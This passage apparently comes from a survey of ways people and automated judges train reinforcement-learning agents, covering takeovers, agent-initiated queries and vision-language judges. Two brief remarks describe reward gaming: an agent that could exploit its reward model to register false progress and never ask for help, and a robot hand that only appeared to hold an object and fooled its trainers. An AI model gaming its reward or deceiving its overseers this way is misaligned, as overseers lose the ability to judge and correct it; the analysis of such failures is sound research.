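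The difference in engagement may have arisen because advisers saw the car respond at once, while judges added a point to the reward of an agent that the researchers had deliberately set to learn slowly. Both groups were mostly content with how long they had taken part. Advisers also felt that the agent followed them better, but the p-value for that difference was 0.1146, which Bignold and colleagues count as significant only because they set their threshold at exactly that value. The judges again favoured praise. On average, 66% of their signals were positive, and no judge gave less than 57%.

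The study measured the trainers, not how well their agents learned. For evidence on agents' learning, Bignold and colleagues refer to the experiments on policy shaping, but the simulated trainers in those experiments also labelled actions as right or wrong.

In theory, advice becomes more valuable as the number of actions grows. Naming the best of eight equally likely actions provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. A right/wrong verdict on one of them, chosen at random, provides only 0.54 bits, because seven out of eight verdicts are "wrong" and each of those rules out just one action. When the only actions are left and right, a perfect answer of either kind provides 1 bit.

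### Taking over too late

A trainer who corrects the agent while it acts both judges its behavior and shows it what to do. In HG-DAgger, a standard method, the trainer watches the agent, takes the controls when it goes wrong, and hands them back when it is safe. The agent then learns to imitate what she did. She has to watch constantly, but she demonstrates only where the agent needs help, including in states that an ordinary demonstration would miss.

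If a supervisor corrects an agent late, the agent learns the wrong lesson. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe a robot that veers off its path while its supervisor waits until it is about to hit a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. They measured the effect of such delays on a simulated humanoid robot, with a program in place of the human trainer. Given equal amounts of data, HG-DAgger's average return was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

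Their remedy, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), asks the trainer to say how late she was and works backwards from her answer:

1. She rates each takeover from 1 to 4. A 1 means that she reacted to a minor mistake, a 2 that a crash was about ten steps away or the agent had slowed badly, a 3 that it needed help immediately, and a 4 that she was too late.
2. The program pairs a stretch of behaviour that led to a takeover with one that didn't. It marks the first as worse if the trainer was at least as tolerant then as she was during the other.
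3. It fits a cost function to these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. To keep the costs realistic, it also adds random noise to the trainer's own actions and teaches the function that more noise costs more.
4. It trains a new policy to imitate her takeovers and to keep the predicted cost low everywhere else.

Step 2 needs its condition because a takeover at level 1 can't be compared with behaviour she let pass at level 3, when she was more tolerant and might have ignored something worse. But if she took over at level 3, the behaviour must have been worse than anything she let pass at level 3 or below.

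Human trainers supervised three simulated driving tasks. In the table, a run ends early if the car crashes, leaves the road or drives on the wrong side.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger data plus human comparisons | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: distance | 510 | 513 | 928 |
| Highway: ended early | 85% | 83% | 34% |
| Roundabout: completed | 61% | 65% | 72% |
| Roundabout: ended early | 36% | 32% | 24% |
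| Intersection: completed | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| Intersection: ended early | 45% | 46% | 40% |

For the middle column, people also compared pairs of clips: 2,200 in Highway, 800 in Roundabout and 1,000 in Intersection, or roughly one pair for every takeover. The comparisons made almost no difference in Highway, while a rating from 1 to 4 after each takeover helped a great deal. With an older method, which treated everything shortly before a takeover as bad and everything earlier as good, every Highway run ended early.

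Trainers have to give honest ratings. The researchers had told them how tolerant to be, and when they used these targets in place of the trainers' own ratings, the distance fell to 706 and 58% of runs ended early. Some of the lateness was deliberate because of the targets, so the experiment doesn't show how late people would be without instructions.

On the humanoid, with 150 simulated takeovers and long delays, LfDI raised the return from 3,344 to 3,863, recovering about 60% of the return lost to the delays. The version with comparisons reached 3,739, and the difference between the two was well within the variation between results.

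### Letting the agent decide when to ask

Someone who supervises an agent all the time can do little else. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) proposes that the agent ask for help only when its progress stalls. Under the paper's rule, SPARQ, the agent asks if its results have fallen by more than a set amount or have not improved for a set number of steps. The trainer then chooses the action. The agent must wait before asking again, and it can ask only a fixed number of questions in total.

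They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that picks up a cube, with a program as the trainer:

| When the agent asks | Final success rate | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalls | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ needed half as many questions as asking at every step, but asking at random needed slightly fewer than SPARQ. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, and they are surely right. The agent receives the cube's two coordinates and must output the two coordinates to reach for, so it only has to copy its input, and help is useful almost anywhere. SPARQ did spread its questions more evenly over time, which might suit the person answering better.

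The rule also needs a reliable measure of progress, which SPARQ took from the environment reward and the distance to the cube. An agent that instead measured progress by the approval its reward model predicted could exploit that model, register steady progress, and never ask for help.

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodgríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent ask about the actions it is least sure of. After an episode, it combines the environment reward with earlier feedback to work out the probability p that each action it took was the best one available. With n possible actions, its uncertainty is

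u = −p′·log₂ p′ − (1 − p′)·log₂(1 − p′), where p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/(n − 1))

The value of u is highest when p is 1/n, which means the agent knows nothing about the action. With four actions, u is 1 when p is 25%, 0.81 when p is 50% and 0.22 when p is 90%. The agent asks about the actions with the highest u.

The method extends policy shaping to several trainers and estimates how reliable each one is. The experiments used four programs as trainers, which gave the right answer 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. Even the last is useful once the method estimates that it is usually wrong. If all four label an action right, the odds that it is right are 9 · 4 · 1.5 · 0.43, or about 23 to 1. If the first three label it right and the last labels it wrong, the odds rise to 126 to 1.

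In a small Pac-Man game, an agent that estimated the reliability of its feedback did well at every level tested, while one that assumed 80% reliability did badly when that assumption was wrong. The benefit of choosing questions carefully varied between tasks and was negligible in Taxi. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, it raised a measure of learning speed only from 38.3 to 38.6 on one map, but from 19.1 to 26.4 on the map with the fewest safe routes. When many routes are acceptable, the agent may be unsure which is best even though the choice hardly matters.

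The most practical test used a medical simulator in which the agent gives insulin to virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. These are the percentages of time that their blood glucose stayed in the healthy range during training:

| Virtual patient | No feedback | Random questions | Most uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

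Most of the gain came from having any feedback. The simulation may also overstate the remaining gain, because the programs answering the questions were as accurate on hard ones as on easy ones. If people also find it hard to judge the actions the agent is uncertain about, asking about those actions will produce more wrong answers.

### Does the judge have to be a person?

GUIDE replaces its trainer with a network trained to copy her ratings. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can judge behaviour without any ratings to copy. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses one in place of the trainer in PEBBLE. The designer describes the goal in a sentence. Given two images of the agent's behaviour, the model describes how well each meets the goal, then picks one or reports no difference. The program discards the undecided pairs and fits a reward model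 to the rest.

On six of seven tasks, all but folding a cloth, these agents matched or beat agents trained on comparisons computed from the true reward. When a robot arm had to sweep a cube into a hole, agents trained on the automated judge's comparisons did better, probably because the true reward also gave points for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. Asking the automated judge for a score instead of a comparison worked worse on every task. In the drawer task, the judge seems to have scored most images 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere.

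Success on CartPole, one of the seven tasks, is weak evidence for this kind of judge because a much simpler measure of how well an image matches a description solved it too. A single image shows the pole's angle but not how fast it is falling. *LAPP* (Jian and colleagues, 2025) avoids that limit by giving a language model the recorded states and actions, which few people could judge by reading. The model's preferences helped train a four-legged robot to do a backflip, which hand-written rewards and standard rewards written by language models had failed to produce.

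Newer models have not made automated judging reliable on simple robot tasks. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, repeated RL-VLM-F with GPT-5.6 Luna and 100,000 steps of practice:

| Task | Success with the automated judge | Success with a perfect source of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 92% | 86% |
| Closing a door | 39% | 100% |
| Pressing a button | 28% | 88% |

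Asking the model to rank three to five images at once raised the best results to 54% for the door and 45% for the button, but with five runs per method, these gains could be due to chance. The three tasks were also among the easier ones for the model to judge. Katkuri and colleagues had to try several tasks and camera positions to find any that worked, and they made the robot transparent so that it wouldn't block the view.

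Each agent learned from up to 728 comparisons. A person could make that many in about an hour at the rate Ibarz and colleagues assumed, so the model saved very little human time per agent. People didn't judge the same images, so it isn't clear whether they would have done better than the model on the door and the button.

*R³* (2026) compares automated judges with people, but on robots' written answers about a scene rather than on their behaviour. Three people and three models scored 100 answers. Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the people's majority verdict on 90, 91 and 93 answers respectively, while the individual people agreed with it on 94.7 on average. The comparison slightly favours the people, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. These models therefore judge answers to short, well-defined questions about as well as a person does.

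Designers can also split the labelling between a small model and a more reliable judge. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) keep the labels for pairs that the model labels with high confidence and send the rest to the judge, whose answers also improve the model. This cut the number of questions to the judge by up to 80% without making the agents perform worse.

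*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the person as the judge but has a language model write the rewards. In each round, the model writes six reward functions as code, the program trains an agent on each, and the person picks the best and worst of the six videos. The model uses those choices to write the next six functions. Five rounds take 49 comparisons in total. Each round takes nine, five to find the best video and four to find the worst of the rest, and choosing among the five winners at the end takes another four.

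With simulated choices, ICPL needed less than a thirtieth as many comparisons as ordinary preference learning. The reported scores for ICPL and its competitors are the best of five experiments, so they don't show how often a single attempt succeeds. Each attempt also trains 30 agents, which saves human time but uses more computing. ICPL also worked with real people on five tasks, and it taught a humanoid robot to jump with both legs, a task for which the researchers had no score.

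Language models can supply demonstrations too. In *MimicAgent* (2026), a language model turns a description of a skill into rough movements for a four-legged robot, which learns by imitating them. The method is based on the view that people and language models find it far easier to sketch a movement than to write a reward for it.

### Which errors automated judges share and which they add

Automated judges are less accurate on the pairs that people also find difficult. In RL-VLM-F, the model's accuracy rose as the difference in progress between the two images grew. Automated judges are also limited to what the camera shows, so a robot hand that only appears to hold an object could fool a model, as it fooled OpenAI's trainers.

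They don't get tired, react late or lose interest. Against that, they add errors of their own:

- They can be sensitive to the camera angle, as Katkuri and colleagues found.
- They misread objects that people recognise. One judge in *R³* occasionally took a red pentagon for a red moon.
- They can label the same pair differently on different occasions. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, add a double check for this reason.
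- A model that is too weak may teach nothing. In early tests by Katkuri and colleagues, a smaller model produced no successes at all on a reaching task.

Voting helps less with an automated judge than with people, because fifty answers from one model can all contain the same error. The model also judges by the description it was given, while a person who sees the agent do something unexpected can change her mind about what she wants.

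The times below come from the studies discussed here and earlier, and the tasks differ too much for a strict ranking.

| Method | Skill required | Human time | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good/bad signals | Recognising good behaviour as it happens | 10 to 25 minutes of steady attention | Slow tasks with visible progress |
| Comparisons | Telling which clip is better | About 1 hour for a simple robot, 7 for an Atari game | Results that people can recognise but not produce |
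| Demonstrations | Performing the task well | 10 to 15 short episodes | Tasks with familiar controls |
| Advice | Knowing the best next action | One short session | Fast tasks where the best action changes slowly |
| Takeovers | Performing the task and reacting in time | 800 to 2,200 takeovers, with constant watching | Agents that are already fairly good but make costly mistakes |
| Answers on request | Judging or choosing a single action | Unknown, as the trainers were simulated | Tasks with few acceptable routes |
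| Choosing between rewards written by a language model | Picking the best and worst video | 30 videos in five rounds | Behaviour that is hard to score, if computing is cheap |
| Automated judge | Describing the goal and choosing a camera view | A few minutes, plus time to check the judge | Goals that are obvious in a picture |
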